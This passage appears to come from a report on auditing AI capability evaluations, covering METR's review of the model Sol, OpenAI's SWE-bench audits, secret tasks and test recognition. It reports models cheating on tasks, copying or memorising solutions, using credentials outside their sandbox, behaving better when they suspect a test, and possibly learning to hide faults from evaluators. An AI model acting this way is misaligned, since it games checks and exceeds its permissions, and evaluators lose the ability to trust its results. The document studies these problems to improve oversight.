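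Excluding the cheating attempts is a less neutral compromise than it looks, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. This produced the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

A better test would be to fix the bugs and run those tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so an auditor could repeat some tasks with a clearer ban on shortcuts. The 11.3-hour figure was too low if the model then solves them honestly, but not if it fails.

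METR regards none of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but because the independent measurement was inconclusive, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own results, and an outside test should remove that dependence.

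### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI carried out two large audits of public coding benchmarks in 2026. In both benchmarks, a model changes real software projects and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome because its models compete on these benchmarks and it had created SWE-bench Verified. It did so in 2024 by having engineers select 500 problems from an earlier set.

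*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

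The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems the researchers audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may have the opposite flaw, tests so weak that wrong solutions pass, and an auditor who studies only failures won't find it.

Selecting problems this way can also favour the auditor's model if anyone uses the findings to correct scores. In an invented example, models X and Y each solve 362 of 500 problems. X's developer reviews only the 138 that X failed, finds 82 flawed and removes them. X now has 362 out of 418, or 86.6%. If Y had solved 30 of the removed problems, Y now has 332 out of 418, or 79.4%, and X leads by 7 points. Every removed problem was flawed, but nobody looked for flaws in the problems that only Y had failed.

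OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of correcting the scores this way, and advised others to stop too. Dropping a benchmark can also help a company that is behind on it, so an auditor should check the standings on the date of the announcement.

The second finding was that three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the problem descriptions or original human solutions for some tasks, which suggests they had seen them in training. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question each model over up to 15 turns per problem. It first reported the fault in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on one of them showed that it had memorised a project's release notes. OpenAI published examples from each developer's model but no rates, so readers can't tell which developer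 gained most.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it has since withdrawn that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

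This audit was better designed in two respects. The filter screened for several kinds of flaw, including weak tests, instead of starting from one model's failures. The engineers also formed their own view of each task before they read the automatic analysis. But nobody describes a human review of the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The engineers marked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents, so the filter may also have missed some tasks with weak tests.

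OpenAI's figures also imply that models pass tasks they should fail. Leaving aside weak tests, about 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that should make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those could score at most 77%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some of the faults may be mild enough for a model to pass by guessing well, or models may have memorised or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

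A contestant's audit is still useful, because contestants have the logs, the money and the motive to find faults. It would be easier to trust if the auditor reviewed a random sample of all the tasks, or every task that any leading developer's model had failed, and published a verdict for each one. Rivals could then recalculate their own scores and object to particular verdicts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is more credible because it contradicted the company's earlier advice.

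### Secret tasks

Developers have good reasons to keep some tasks secret. Publishing questions about biological weapons could help people make them, and training models on public problems, such as those in SWE-bench, can inflate their scores. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks.

If a developer's tasks are confidential, the best available option is to let a few outsiders see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to part of the audit team on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that can't be shared directly. Reading the tasks is better than reading a summary, because a task's faults are often in its details.

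In its review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal research evaluations and a staff survey, only some of which METR had seen. METR (2026) still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and its framing. An outsider can therefore reject an argument without seeing all the evidence, although accepting one with the same limited access is harder.

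A developer could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the entire task file, before it runs the test. Changing any task later would change the code. An auditor with access to the file could therefore confirm that the tasks are the original ones, though the public would still have to trust the auditor. The hash wouldn't show whether the tasks are any good, or whether the developer discarded others before it made the file.

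### Suites that are too easy or too hard

If every model passes a task suite, the suite can neither favour one model much nor distinguish between them. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests. Finding no DIF in such a dataset would mean very little, because there are almost no failures to compare.

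For dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. If a model solves none of 50 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 6%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times. Mowshowitz doubts that exercises like Anthropic's biology trial, which had low feasibility scores, would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

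Developers can add tasks of medium difficulty and give credit for completed steps, so that they can see progress before a model finishes a whole task. When they replace an exhausted suite, they should keep some of the old tasks and run old models on the new ones, so that the auditor can compare scores between the two suites. Nobody has a good solution yet for the longest tasks. METR considers its own suite unreliable far below 270 hours, and tasks that take a person several weeks are expensive to write and check.

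### Too few comparable models

The small number of models weakens DIF analysis more than the other checks. Stewart and colleagues say that nobody has established whether its more elaborate forms work with groups as small and closely related as theirs.

Safeguards make the shortage worse, because an auditor who tests a rival's public model on hacking tasks may record a refusal as a lack of skill. Anthropic could disable the safeguards on Opus 5.5 when it needed a comparison for Mythos 5.2, but it can't do that to a competitor's closed model. Developers could agree to run each other's tasks on their own unrestricted models and exchange the scores, with an outside evaluator watching both runs. Until then, the auditor can rerun the same model with one design choice changed, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses, though this can't show whether the tasks suit one developer's models.

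### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2's behaviour in practice is harder to predict because it often suspects it is being tested. METR observed that Sol also reasoned a good deal about its test environment.

A developer's own tasks could unintentionally favour its newest model. If the tasks share a recognisable style and the model has learned to spot it, the model's behaviour improves only in the tests. The sandbox results offer a rough check. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, and recognising the tests could explain the fall. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, though it less often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. So suspicion alone probably doesn't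 explain Mythos 5.2's low rate. This evidence is weak because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An auditor can compare a model's behaviour on the developer's tasks with its behaviour on new tasks in a different style, or on tasks copied from real work. Records of actual use are better, because nobody set them up as tests. Anthropic says it relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was open enough for OpenAI to detect and report.

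That reassurance would weaken if the next model behaved well. METR points out that a model with fewer visible faults may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators can't tell which from a traditional test before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems, and even then they would have to find signs of a problem that the model had learned to hide.
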